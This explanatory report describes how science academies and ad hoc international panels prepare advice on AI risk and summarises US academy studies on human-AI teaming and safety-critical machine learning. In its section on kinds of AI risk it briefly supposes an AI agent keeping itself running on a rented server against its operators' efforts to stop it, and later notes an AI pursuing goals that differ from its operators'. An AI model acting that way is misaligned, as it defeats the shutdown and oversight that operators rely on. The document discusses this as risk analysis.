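# What national science academies have said about AI risk

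## What science academies are and what kinds of advice they give

A national science academy is a self-governing body of scientists that elects its own new members. The state recognises it as a source of scientific advice. The oldest academies date from the seventeenth century and began as learned societies, where members met to discuss experiments and publish results. Many still do that work, and they also award prizes and fellowships. Ministries and legislatures now ask academies to judge the evidence on subjects such as climate change, pandemics and energy supply, and in the past decade on artificial intelligence (AI).

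Science academies advise but do not regulate, and governments do not have to follow their recommendations. Their influence depends on their members' standing and on how carefully they prepare their advice. A charter or similar public act usually gives an academy its official role, while its members control its elections and publications. Academies are less independent financially, because much of their advisory work depends on outside funders.

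### The main academies

In the United States, Congress established the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a private institution to advise the nation. The National Academy of Engineering followed in 1964 and the National Academy of Medicine in 1970, both under the same charter. The three work together as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (the National Academies). The U.S. Code's *Services to United States Government* section still requires the National Academy of Sciences to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report on any subject of science or art" when the government asks. The academy may take no payment beyond its actual expenses.

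Experts can help write an academy's advice without being elected to it. About 6,000 experts, who need not be members, volunteer for the US academies' studies and events each year, according to the National Academies' *Who We Are* page. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), for example, was completed by ten experts, only two of whom are marked as academy members in its author list. The others came mostly from universities, with one each from IBM and Microsoft.

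Britain's Royal Society, founded in 1660, is a registered charity with a Royal Charter. Its members, called Fellows, elect a governing Council from among themselves, according to the society's *Governance* page.

Germany's academy, the Leopoldina, is slightly older. Four physicians founded it in 1652, and the federal and state governments made it the national academy in 2008. It has about 1,700 members from more than 30 countries. An existing member proposes each candidate, and the academy's Presidium then holds the election in several stages. The Leopoldina writes in *The German National Academy of Sciences at a Glance* (2025) that it went on choosing members without state influence even in communist East Germany, where it was based, and that it took many of them from the West.

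The French Académie des sciences, which Louis XIV's minister Colbert founded in 1666, has closer ties to the state. It belongs to the Institut de France, a public institution under the protection of the French president.

Academies also work together through the InterAcademy Partnership, an umbrella body for 150 national, regional and global academies, with four regional networks and secretariats in Washington and Trieste. The academies of the G7 and G20 countries have also met every year since 2005 to prepare joint advice for the summits of their heads of government. The Partnership's *A comparative analysis of themes across S- and G-Statements* (2024) traces this practice in detail.

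### Who pays for the advice

The US academies receive no direct appropriation from Congress. Federal agencies and private foundations pay for individual projects instead. In 2012 the National Academies said that about 85 percent of their funding was federal and the rest came from foundations and their own funds. Open Philanthropy, for example, paid for the 2025 study of safety-critical machine learning. The study carries the usual notice that its conclusions do not necessarily reflect the funder's views.

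Under this arrangement, sponsors have more influence over which subjects are studied than over what a committee concludes. They do not write the findings, but a study without a sponsor may never start. An academy may therefore have said nothing about a risk because its members thought the risk minor, or only because nobody commissioned a study.

Federal money has also become less secure. Zhang (2026) reports in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* that spending at the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm, fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025. Spending on committee meetings and staff fell faster, by 14 percent. The council lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Privately funded work is only partly protected, since staff shortages have slowed philanthropic projects too, according to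 Randy Schekman, who chairs a current study.

The academies faced a further threat in 2026, when 11 Republican members of Congress attacked them over a chapter on climate science in a reference manual. The American Institute of Physics reported that the White House then signalled interest in investigating whether to suspend or debar the academies, which would cut them off from federal funding. The dispute was still open in late September, when Federal News Network published *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026).

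The Leopoldina has steadier funding. The federal research ministry provides 80 percent of its public funding, and the state of Saxony-Anhalt provides the other 20 percent. This money funds the institution as a whole, so the Leopoldina has less need to find a sponsor for each statement, though it still depends on government budgets.

### Kinds of document and their authority

A document published under an academy's name may give anything from the institution's position to the opinion of one speaker at a meeting. The table ranks document types from most to least institutional authority. It is based on the US National Academies' definitions of their own main types, with joint statements and discussion papers added.

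| Document | Whose view it gives | Policy recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus study | The academies as an institution, within the study's written charge | Usually |
| Joint statement | The academies that sign it | Yes |
| Rapid expert consultation | The authors | No |
| Discussion paper | The authors, who may disagree on some points | Options or suggestions, in the authors' own name |
| Workshop proceedings | Each speaker separately | None from the academy |

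In a consensus study, a committee of experts agrees on findings, conclusions and usually recommendations, and independent reviewers then criticise the draft. The National Academies say the final report "represents the position of the National Academies on the statement of task", which is the written charge that fixes which questions the committee may answer. The institution takes no position on anything outside that charge. The machine learning committee, for instance, set aside cybersecurity and a full treatment of the human operator as beyond its scope, though it called both subjects important. Their omission does not mean that the committee judged these risks to be small.

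Several academies sign each joint statement, which gives it wide institutional backing. These statements show what academies were willing to tell heads of government, but they are short and leave little room for evidence or reservations. Readers who want to check the reasoning will usually learn more from a longer document of lower formal rank.

A rapid expert consultation is a short US paper in which a few specialists address a narrow question that already has a body of evidence. The institution reviews the text before release, but the discussion remains the authors' own and contains no policy recommendations. The format is faster but less authoritative, which can be a sensible trade-off on AI.

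Discussion papers are close to this in practice, with only a small difference in rank. In one such series, described on the National Academy of Medicine's *About NAM Perspectives* page, outside experts review each discussion paper, but no paper represents an official position of the academies. To maintain that distinction, the academy's *NAM Perspectives Author Toolkit* bars authors from using the words "report", "recommendations", "conclusions" or "findings" and tells them to write "key insights" or "priority actions" instead.

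The Leopoldina has a similar series, which includes its best-known paper on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), *Generative KI* (Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg, 2024). A philosopher, a lawyer and a computer scientist wrote it, and only the computer scientist was listed as a Leopoldina member. In its press release, *Beyond simple solutions*, the academy described such papers as contributions by their named authors, made outside its formal working groups. A notice at the front of *Generative KI* adds that papers in the series do not necessarily reflect a consensus among their own authors on every point. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the paper's arguments to the Leopoldina.

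Workshop proceedings come last because they record what people said at an event, and the participants don't have to agree. Outsiders review the proceedings, but that review does not make a speaker's opinion the academy's. For example, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* page lists an April 2026 meeting on securing AI systems, with speakers from Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm among others. If an engineer from one of these companies had said there that existing security tools are good enough for AI, it would be wrong to write that "the National Academies concluded that existing tools are good enough", because the opinion would be the engineer's. The academies warn against this mistake. In a workshop record on another subject, the National Academies stated that the speakers' views "have not been endorsed or verified" and that the committee's consensus study would come out later,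 so there was not yet a conclusion to cite.

Other academies publish their own kinds of advice, such as the Royal Society's policy reports and the evidence reviews that European academies prepare for the European Commission's scientific advisors. Readers can classify these the same way, by who agreed to the text and on which questions.

### Kinds of AI risk

The advice in these documents concerns several dangers. Much of it deals with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software and interpreting an image. The most capable of these models at a given time are called frontier models. The label shifts as developers release better models, so two studies of "frontier AI" a year apart may concern quite different models.

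*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) offers a convenient classification of AI risks from outside the academies. It sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with more than 100 contributing experts, under a mandate from the governments that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in England. Their panel was ad hoc, meaning that it came together for one assessment and had no elected membership or permanent study procedure. The US academies also call their study committees "ad hoc", as on the page for the National Academies' *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, but those committees work under an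 institution's standing rules.

Misuse means that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm or commit a crime, in the wording that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, took from the panel's report. The system may work correctly, as when a criminal asks a model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and gets a correct answer. Possible remedies include training the model to refuse such requests, limiting who may use it, and strengthening the hospital's defences.

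The panel's category of malfunctions covers two kinds that are better treated separately. One is accidents, in which a system causes harm nobody wants because it does its job badly. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives examples including invented facts, faulty code and misleading medical advice. Engineers have long dealt with failures of this general type in aircraft and power stations through testing, redundancy and a human who can step in.

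The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The boundary between loss of control and accidents is blurry, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, leave people less time to intervene before a failure does damage. A fault that an operator could have corrected in a slower system may continue. The two risks still require different evidence, since a low error rate suggests that accidents are less likely but gives a regulator little evidence about whether a highly capable system would stay under human direction.

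Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, whether from misuse or from the system itself. Helping someone make a biological weapon would be catastrophic misuse. An agent that kept itself running on a rented server for a week despite its operators' efforts to stop it would be a loss of control, though the only cost might be a small server bill. The distinction matters when reading the academies' work because an academy can study catastrophic misuse closely without addressing loss of control.

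In September 2026, the US academies featured three of their own publications in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026), which began with public worry about the newest models. The three were consensus studies from 2025 on the future of work and on AI in the life sciences, and a rapid expert consultation from 2026 on cybersecurity. None of their titles refers to loss of control, and the newest publication has the least institutional authority. A short list of highlights cannot settle much, but it raises two questions about the academies' record. What did they conclude about AI risk, as institutions and within the questions they took on? And was their advice timely, given that every report has a cut-off date for new evidence while developers keep releasing new models?

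## How an academy study is made, and how an ad hoc panel differs

What an academy can conclude about AI, and how soon, depends a good deal on the procedure it follows. The US academies use an elaborate procedure for consensus studies and publish the rules in detail. This procedure is a good baseline for comparison with those of the newer government-backed bodies that assess AI.

### Agreeing on the question

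A study usually starts with a sponsor that wants a question answered. Academy staff and members of the academies' standing boards work out the study's statement of task, length and cost with the sponsor. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, the executive committee of the National Research Council's governing board must then approve the task, work plan and budget. The committee often asks for changes and sometimes turns a study down because the question is badly framed or outside the academies' field.

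After that the sponsor has no control over how the committee works, but it can block a substantial change to the study's scope. The National Academies' current *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* requires every sponsor to agree before a committee can make such a change, for example because a new kind of AI system has appeared since the study began.

Under the same rules, the academies will not take on work "for which an evidence base is insufficient", and they avoid projects that would require value judgements or look like advocacy. They also want each project to have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice. These rules are sensible for an institution that depends on its reputation, but they favour subjects with an established literature. A study of AI systems that do not exist yet is harder to justify than one of machine learning in aircraft, which can draw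 on decades of safety engineering.

### Choosing the committee

Staff collect suggestions for members from many sources and propose a slate. Officials at several levels review it, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, which the academies post online for public comment. The provisional members fill in disclosure forms. At their first meeting they discuss conflicts of interest and whether the committee has the right mix of expertise and views. The academies can still add or replace people before the committee becomes final. For their 2016 study of genetically engineered crops, for example, the academies added three members after public comments and two resignations.

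The academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a point of view. Under the definition in force at the time of the crop study, a conflict was an interest, ordinarily financial, that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. A person with a conflict normally can't serve on the committee unless the academies judge the conflict unavoidable and promptly disclose it. Members may hold strong opinions, which the academies try to balance across the committee. In a study of AI regulation, an engineer with a large shareholding in an AI developer would probably have a conflict, while a researcher who had publicly called AI dangerous would have a point of view.

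Outside investigators have questioned how well this screening works. In 2006, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group, reviewed 21 committees and found that at least 56 of their 320 experts had had a financial tie within the past five years to a company or industry relevant to the committee's topic (Schmidt 2006, *Research Issues*). It found no evidence that these ties had altered any conclusions, and it did not evaluate the quality of the reports. Merrill Goozner, who co-wrote the review, asked whether industry ties make committees less bold.

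For *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, Krimsky and Schwab (2017) searched patents, journal disclosures, CVs and news articles for each member of the crop committee. They found financial conflicts for six of the 20 members, whereas the academies' report had said that the committee identified none. Schwab worked for an advocacy group, Food & Water Watch. The paper also used a stricter test than the academies did. It counted ties from the three years before the study and set no minimum value for shareholdings, while the academies looked at current interests and at holdings above $10,000. This difference explains little of the result, because none of the six cases involved shares, and five of the six people had patents or industry funding while they served.

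According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the academies at first defended their process and objected to the stricter test, though one official conceded that their measures might need updating. In May 2017 they began to publish authors' conflicts in the reports themselves, according to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. They adopted another new policy in September 2021, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, still considered it inadequate and called for "major ethics reform" (POGO 2021). Conflicts are hard to avoid in AI because many of the people who know the newest systems best work for the companies that build them. None of these critics showed that committees with conflicts reached different conclusions from committees without them, so Goozner's question remains open.

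### Evidence, deliberation and dissent

A committee gathers evidence from outsiders in meetings that are normally open to the public, and it keeps their written submissions in a file that anyone can inspect. It then deliberates and drafts its report in private. The academies publish only a short summary of each closed meeting and the names of those present. Meeting in private keeps sponsors and interest groups away from the drafting, but it also hides which claims the members argued about and dropped.

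Members try to agree on a text that all of them can sign. A member who cannot accept it has the right to publish a dissenting opinion in the report, so one person cannot block the rest. A member can also resign, as Werner Damm of the University of Oldenburg did from the committee on safety-critical machine learning in July 2024. The National Academies listed the date beside his name without giving a reason. Many people leave committees for ordinary reasons such as illness or workload, so a resignation alone is poor evidence of a dispute.

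### Review and release

When all the committee members are satisfied with the draft, the academies send it and the statement of task to outside experts. The committee sees the experts' comments but not their names. Under the National Academies' guidelines, reviewers should judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the report answers its task, "not whether they concur with the findings". The committee must respond to the comments but does not have to accept them.

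One or two outside monitors then decide whether the committee has responded adequately. They can ask for further changes before recommending approval, and the academies' Office of Peer Review makes the final decision. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University and Barbara Grosz of Harvard oversaw the review of the machine learning study. The sponsor receives the report only after approval and cannot suggest changes.

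The academies publish the reviewers' names but never their comments, and they ask reviewers to delete the draft. The reviewers of the machine learning study did not see its final version, and nobody asked them to endorse its conclusions. A well-known name on the reviewers' page does not necessarily mean that the person agreed with the study.

The academies correct small factual mistakes soon after publishing a report, but they do not revise it when the science changes. They may return to the subject in a new study, which has to go through every stage again.

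### The legal basis

Part of this procedure comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs committees that advise the federal government. Congress passed it because such committees were multiplying without enough oversight, according to *Federal Research* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In December 1997 Congress added section 15, which applies to the National Academy of Sciences and now appears in the U.S. Code as *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*.

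Section 15 works by restricting the agencies that receive the advice. When an academy committee works under an agreement with a federal agency, no agency may use its advice unless the study met certain conditions:

- no agency or federal officer managed or controlled the committee;
- the academy published the members' names and short biographies and gave the public a chance to comment;
- the academy made its best efforts to exclude relevant conflicts of interest, balance the membership and ensure that the final report reflected its own independent judgement;
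- the public could attend meetings at which the committee gathered data from outsiders, and could read summaries of the other meetings;
- the academy released the final report and the names of the principal outside reviewers.

Secret and other legally protected material is exempt. The academies' own rules, not the section, require consensus, a right to dissent and anonymous review. GAO noted that the academies already had procedures for choosing committees and reviewing reports before 1997.

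As written, section 15 covers only studies made under an agreement with a federal agency, so it seems not to cover the machine learning study, which Open Philanthropy funded. This makes little difference in practice, because the National Academies say that their formal advisory committees follow policies designed to comply with the section.

### The Royal Society's working groups

In Britain, the Royal Society's elected members have more direct control. A standing committee of its Council decides the programme of policy work, according to the society's *Science Policy Committee* page, so the society can take up a subject without waiting for a ministry to commission it. A working group of Fellows and other experts prepares the report. The Council then reviews major reports, according to the society's *Science Policy Centre Prospectus*. The Academy of Medical Sciences, also British, adds a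 formal step in which a committee chaired by a Fellow reviews each major report before the academy's Council approves it.

The US academies' members also have a role at the end of a study, because a committee of members oversees the review system. But the decision there depends on whether the authors have answered their reviewers. In London, the body that reviews the text could be more cautious because it is also responsible for the society's reputation.

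### Three ad hoc bodies

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and leads its writing team of more than 30 people. Early drafts go to subject specialists. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its outside reviewers included the Royal Society, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

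The team can also change its scope between editions. In 2026 it dropped subjects such as bias and copyright to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Bengio argues in the foreword that careful analysis of these risks is especially valuable because uncertainty is high. The US academies, by contrast, treat limited evidence as a reason to decline a study.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They first met in March and wrote their first report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are the elected co-chairs. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes itself as a broad consensus and says no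 member has to endorse every point. The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The Singapore Consensus has the narrower purpose of agreeing on priorities for technical AI safety research. Its 2026 edition came out of a two-day meeting in Singapore in May, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updates the 2025 edition with proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other sources. The participants and a 14-person steering committee commented on the draft over several rounds of revision.

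| | US consensus study | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the authors | Academy staff propose them and the academy's president approves the provisional list | The chair leads the writing team; governments nominate advisers only | The UN General Assembly appoints all 40 members | Lead writers draft the text; a steering committee and conference participants contribute |
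| Who pays or provides staff | Mostly federal agencies, with foundations and other sponsors | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Montreal research institute, provide the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund support it; the UN provides the secretariat | Singapore organised the meeting; a Singapore government agency and two non-profits provided the secretariat |
| Who may edit or veto | The committee writes; monitors and the review office must approve; sponsors may not edit | The writing team decides; the chair has ultimate responsibility | The panel decides | The writers revise after comments from the steering committee and participants |
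| How disagreement appears | A member may publish a dissent | A disclaimer says that contributors may not share the report's views | A disclaimer says that members need not endorse every point | The text keeps to points of broad consensus |
| Recommendations | Usually | No specific policy recommendations | None that prescribe policy | Research priorities only |
| Updates | A new study | A new edition about once a year, with shorter interim updates | A yearly report and thematic briefs | New editions in 2025 and 2026 |

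The three ad hoc bodies in the table share people and sources. Bengio has a leading role in all three. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* and sat on the Singapore steering committee, and two of the report's other senior advisers are members of the UN panel. The UN panel also cites the report for its central point about an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Agreement among the three bodies about a risk is therefore weaker support than agreement among three unconnected assessments would be. The academies are also connected to these bodies through Thomas Dietterich, who served on the machine learning committee and as a senior adviser to Bengio's report.

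### Does review remove errors or strong claims?

Academy reviewers check that evidence supports each conclusion and that the report states its uncertainties, which should catch mistakes. They also check for an impartial tone, the absence of advocacy and careful treatment of sensitive policy issues, which might lead a committee to soften a correct claim. The rules allow bold conclusions, and a committee may base a conclusion mainly on its members' collective opinion if it says so and gives adequate reasons.

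Nobody appears to have published a test of how review changes academy reports, and such a test would be difficult because drafts and comments are confidential. The InterAcademy Council, which produced joint reports for the world's academies, wrote that revisions after peer review "always improve a report considerably". The Council based this claim on experience with its own process, so the claim is not independent evidence.

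Research on expert groups offers some indirect evidence about the value of deliberation. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts in several workshops to make numerical estimates that could be checked against the truth, discuss them and estimate again. Average accuracy improved substantially after discussion in every workshop, which suggests that deliberation reduces error when questions have checkable answers.

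A study in New Zealand found a different effect. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* compared experts' estimates of risks to coastal ecosystems before and after structured workshops. The experts agreed more closely afterwards, partly because they had clarified their terms and softened extreme positions. They also became less certain and gave wider ranges for possible impacts. The study reported agreement and certainty, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the experts who softened extreme positions were right to do so. The answers to most questions about future AI can't be checked yet either. A moderate academy conclusion on such a question may reflect the removal of bad arguments, or only the averaging of opposed ones.

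The form of the discussion can also affect how accurate a group's judgement is. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. In the nominal group technique, they meet in person and debate one another's estimates under a moderator. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites several studies suggesting that the face-to-face technique is less accurate and reliable than Delphi, and lists groupthink as a risk. Academy committees also deliberate face to face, usually with less structure than either method. Their anonymous review may correct for some of these problems, since a reviewer can criticise an eminent chair without being identified.

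Delphi has its own weaknesses. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review, found that the choice of panel, the design of the questionnaire and the way organisers give feedback all influence the result. The organisers of the Singapore process could have influenced its result in a similar way, because they drafted the text before participants commented on it.

Broad agreement can produce strong conclusions. The UN panel's 40 members come from countries that include the United States, China and Russia, yet the report still warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than risk management, which may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The panel did not have an academy's review system, but it also did not require each member to accept every line. Such a requirement might have led to weaker wording.

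### Independence and expertise

Governments help choose people for both the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel. For Bengio's report, they nominate advisers who comment on a draft, and the writers may reject the comments. This brings in outside knowledge and makes it harder for a government to dismiss the report later, while barely limiting the writers' freedom. On the UN panel, by contrast, the government appointees are the authors. Each has promised not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help with editing answer to the panel on substance.

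The General Assembly also chose its experts for regional and gender balance, which probably widened the panel's expertise. Members come from countries such as Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and the report gives much more attention to language and unequal access than the two other ad hoc documents do in their lists of main risks. For instance, it describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A group of mainly frontier-model specialists could easily have missed such errors.

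The panel loses independence most clearly through its mandate. The General Assembly restricted it to non-military matters, so the report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Member states did not need to edit the text to keep these subjects out. Sponsors of a US study have a comparable influence through the statement of task, although the academies can refuse a badly framed question. The UN panel also calls a United Nations platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. This may well be good advice, but it comes from a UN body with a UN secretariat, and an outside monitor might have asked the panel to justify it further.

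A report led by its chair has different weaknesses. The chair can bring in specialists quickly and keep the text consistent, but the report's balance depends heavily on the chair's judgement. Bengio is well known for his concern about advanced AI. The contributors to his report include people who doubt some of the more dramatic forecasts, such as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who have argued that AI is best understood as a normal technology. But no outside monitor can hold the report back if the writers ignore such people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supplies part of the secretariat, and the report opens with forewords by a British and an Indian minister. The main protection against government influence is the writers' stated discretion over the report.

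A panel's fame and size are poor substitutes for good procedure. Burgman and colleagues found that a group's average estimate after discussion was at least about as accurate as that of its best-regarded member. In one workshop the best-regarded person did slightly better than the group, but the highest-status people often did poorly by comparison. Academy elections and a summit's choice of a celebrated chair both reward reputation, so academies and summit panels need other ways to catch mistakes.

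Larger groups may not help much with accuracy either. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested 58 people in eight groups of five to nine, who made estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. The pooled judgement of all 58 was only as accurate as that of the average small group. The questions concerned natural resources and had numerical answers, so the result may not carry over fully to a long report on AI. But it suggests that the ten people who completed the machine learning study were enough to judge a well-defined question. The main advantage of 100 contributors is that they can cover more subjects, from biological weapons to labour markets, and that more countries and companies will recognise someone they trust among the authors.

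## US National Academies studies of trustworthy AI, human-AI teams and safety-critical machine learning

The US National Academies' most technical work on AI concerns when people can depend on an AI system and how engineers could demonstrate its reliability. In 2021 the academies held a workshop on assessing whether AI is trustworthy. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a consensus study for the Air Force, covered people and AI systems working together. A 2025 consensus study covered machine learning in safety-critical applications, such as cars and surgical robots, where failure can injure people.

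The academies' position on trust has to come from the two studies, because a workshop gives only its speakers' own views. The two committees used the word differently. The Air Force committee thought an operator could trust a system too much or too little, depending on how well it works in the situation at hand. The 2025 committee was more wary. In its chapter on public confidence, the National Academies said they were not asking the public to "broadly trust" safety-critical systems that use machine learning. They wanted people to know the risks and benefits, and they considered standards and regulation important for building confidence.

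### People and AI systems as teams

The 711th Human Performance Wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored *Human-AI Teaming* to find out whether existing research was good enough to guide the design of AI systems for future operations. The Air Force was preparing for "multi-domain operations", in which commanders combine forces in the air, on land, at sea, in space and in cyberspace. These operations produce large volumes of data, and the military hoped AI would process it faster and help with planning and targeting.

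The committee had 11 members, with backgrounds in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), psychology, AI and military operations. They worked on an accelerated nine-month schedule from May 2021, using published research and a two-day online workshop. Much of the research concerned older kinds of automation, such as automated cockpits, and the committee extended the lessons from it to AI.

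According to the National Academies, AI had four main weaknesses. It was brittle: it performed poorly in situations that its programming or training data did not cover. It struggled to recognise objects in noisy conditions and to process language. Its training data could give it biases that nobody noticed. Machine learning also had no model of cause and effect, so in the committee's view it could not predict events or simulate the results of an action.

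The committee concluded in its summary that, for the foreseeable future, AI would "remain inadequate for operating on its own in many complex and novel situations". The introduction uses the stronger phrase "most novel situations", and a page later the committee dropped the qualifier and called AI systems incapable of adequate performance in novel situations. The summary's version is the easiest to defend because it allows that AI may perform well in some situations.

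By late 2026 even that version looks too pessimistic about what AI can do. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that machine learning cannot work out the consequences of an action. The committee did expect its list of weaknesses to change, and it gave no date for the end of the "foreseeable future".

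The committee's judgement has held up better for military operations, the setting it had in mind, than for software and mathematics. A programming agent can test its code by running it, and a proof checker can confirm a proof, so mistakes are found quickly and with little effort. A command post has no equivalent check. Reports from the field may be false, an adversary is trying to exploit the system's weaknesses, and nobody can repeat a failed operation to see what went wrong. Success in software and mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that AI could run a military operation without people.

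### Why people are poor supervisors

If AI cannot work alone, people have to supervise it. The committee's review of research on this supervision is probably the most durable part of the study, because the problems it describes do not depend on AI being weak. Operators often misunderstand what an automated system is doing. They get bored and turn to other tasks while it works well, then face a sudden burst of work when it fails. They notice problems more slowly than people who do the task by hand. Their skills fade with disuse, and newcomers who only supervise may never acquire them.

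An automated adviser improves human decisions when it is right, but it also makes the people overseeing it more likely to make the same error when it is wrong. A human reviewer is therefore not an independent check on AI. The committee expected these problems to continue as AI became more capable. Some could well get worse, since operators have less reason to stay alert when failures are rare.

The committee's answer was to design the people and the AI system as a team, with the human generally in authority for both ethical and practical reasons. It did not assume that such a team would beat a person or an AI system working alone. In its judgement that would happen only if people could do four things:

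- understand and predict what the AI system will do;
- trust it to an appropriate degree;
- make accurate decisions based on its output;
- control it in time and in an appropriate way.

Human teammates normally share a goal, and much of the research on teams assumes they do. The word "team" may therefore not suit a group that includes an AI system, which may pursue something slightly different from what its operators want, for instance because its designers specified the task badly. The committee partly covered this by calling for research on "goal alignment", but it treated it as a coordination problem, such as keeping everyone's plans up to date during a mission.

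### Situation awareness, transparency and trust

The National Academies committee used a definition of situation awareness, or knowing what is going on, that has three levels: perceiving the relevant things nearby, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next. A drone operator might see a blip on a screen, recognise it as a friendly aircraft, and expect it to cross the drone's path in a minute. Each level depends on the one before. The committee cited a review that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed.

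Each member of a team needs the awareness that their own job requires, and members whose jobs overlap need the same understanding of the overlapping part. The committee applied this to AI teammates too. An AI teammate may need a model of the task, of the state of its human colleagues and of its own limits, so that it can hand over work before it fails. The committee called an AI's model of its own limits "AI self-awareness" and added that the term did not imply any form of consciousness.

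Some AI systems act too fast for this kind of cooperation. The committee described "on-the-loop" control, in which a person is not expected to notice or stop an error before it happens and can only switch the system off or change its behavior afterwards. This is much weaker control than "human oversight" usually suggests. The committee said that keeping operators aware of events in such settings would need new breakthroughs.

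Transparency makes it possible for operators to stay aware of what an AI system is doing. The committee found that showing them this in real time can make up for much of the attention they lose when they stop doing a task by hand. But too much information would overload them, so researchers still had to work out what to show and when. The National Academies also observed that most research on explaining AI decisions served the people who build the systems, and far less served those who use them under time pressure.

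Trust depends on whether an operator can see how confident a system is and why. That information gives the operator some basis for deciding when to rely on the system and turn to other work. The committee wanted researchers to study how trust changes over time and how it spreads through larger groups, and to measure distrust separately instead of treating it as a low level of trust.

### The 57 research objectives

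The committee turned these needs into 57 research objectives in nine groups. The examples in the table come from the summary table of objectives in the National Academies' prepublication text.

| Group | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Team effectiveness | 4 | Measuring how often AI promises more than it delivers |
| Team processes | 2 | Teamwork skills for multi-domain operations |
| Situation awareness | 7 | AI awareness of human teammates |
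| Transparency and explainability | 9 | Explaining what a system has learned and how it has changed |
| Interaction | 9 | On-the-loop control |
| Trust | 6 | Investigations of distrust |
| Human and AI bias | 5 | Biases from small datasets |
| Training | 6 | Calibrating what people expect of AI teammates |
| Human-systems integration | 9 | Testing systems that keep evolving |

Human-systems integration, the last group, means taking users and their working conditions into account throughout a system's design and life. The committee illustrated the need for it with an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease. The system was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of local conditions its developers discovered only after deploying it there. The committee also warned of drift, in which the world gradually changes until it no longer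 matches the data a system was trained on. It proposed that the Air Force create an AI maintenance workforce to watch for drift.

The committee sorted the 57 objectives into near-term, mid-term and far-term work over about 15 years, but did not rank them further. The National Academies said full prioritisation was impossible because all 57 mattered. This made the list less useful to a sponsor deciding what to fund. The US Navy, which wanted to adopt AI faster, sought further work to turn the objectives into specific projects and rank them by need and feasibility.

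Researchers have continued to study human-AI teams, but not through the single programme the committee had in mind. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, found the field still fragmented. Many studies focused on one phase of teamwork or one problem, such as getting people's trust to the right level, and neglected how teams adapt over time.

### What the 2025 study meant by safety

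Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic AI risk, paid for the study of safety-critical machine learning, though the study had a narrower focus. For this study, the National Academies defined safety as "the preservation and protection of physical well-being of persons, property, and environment". A safety-critical system, such as a braking system, a ventilator or the controls of a nuclear reactor, is one whose failure can harm any of these.

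Under this definition no system is perfectly safe. Safety engineers list the harms a system could cause, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and combine the two into a measure of risk. A system is safe if its risk is below the level society will tolerate in that setting. That level can be very low, as in aviation. The National Academies cited a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

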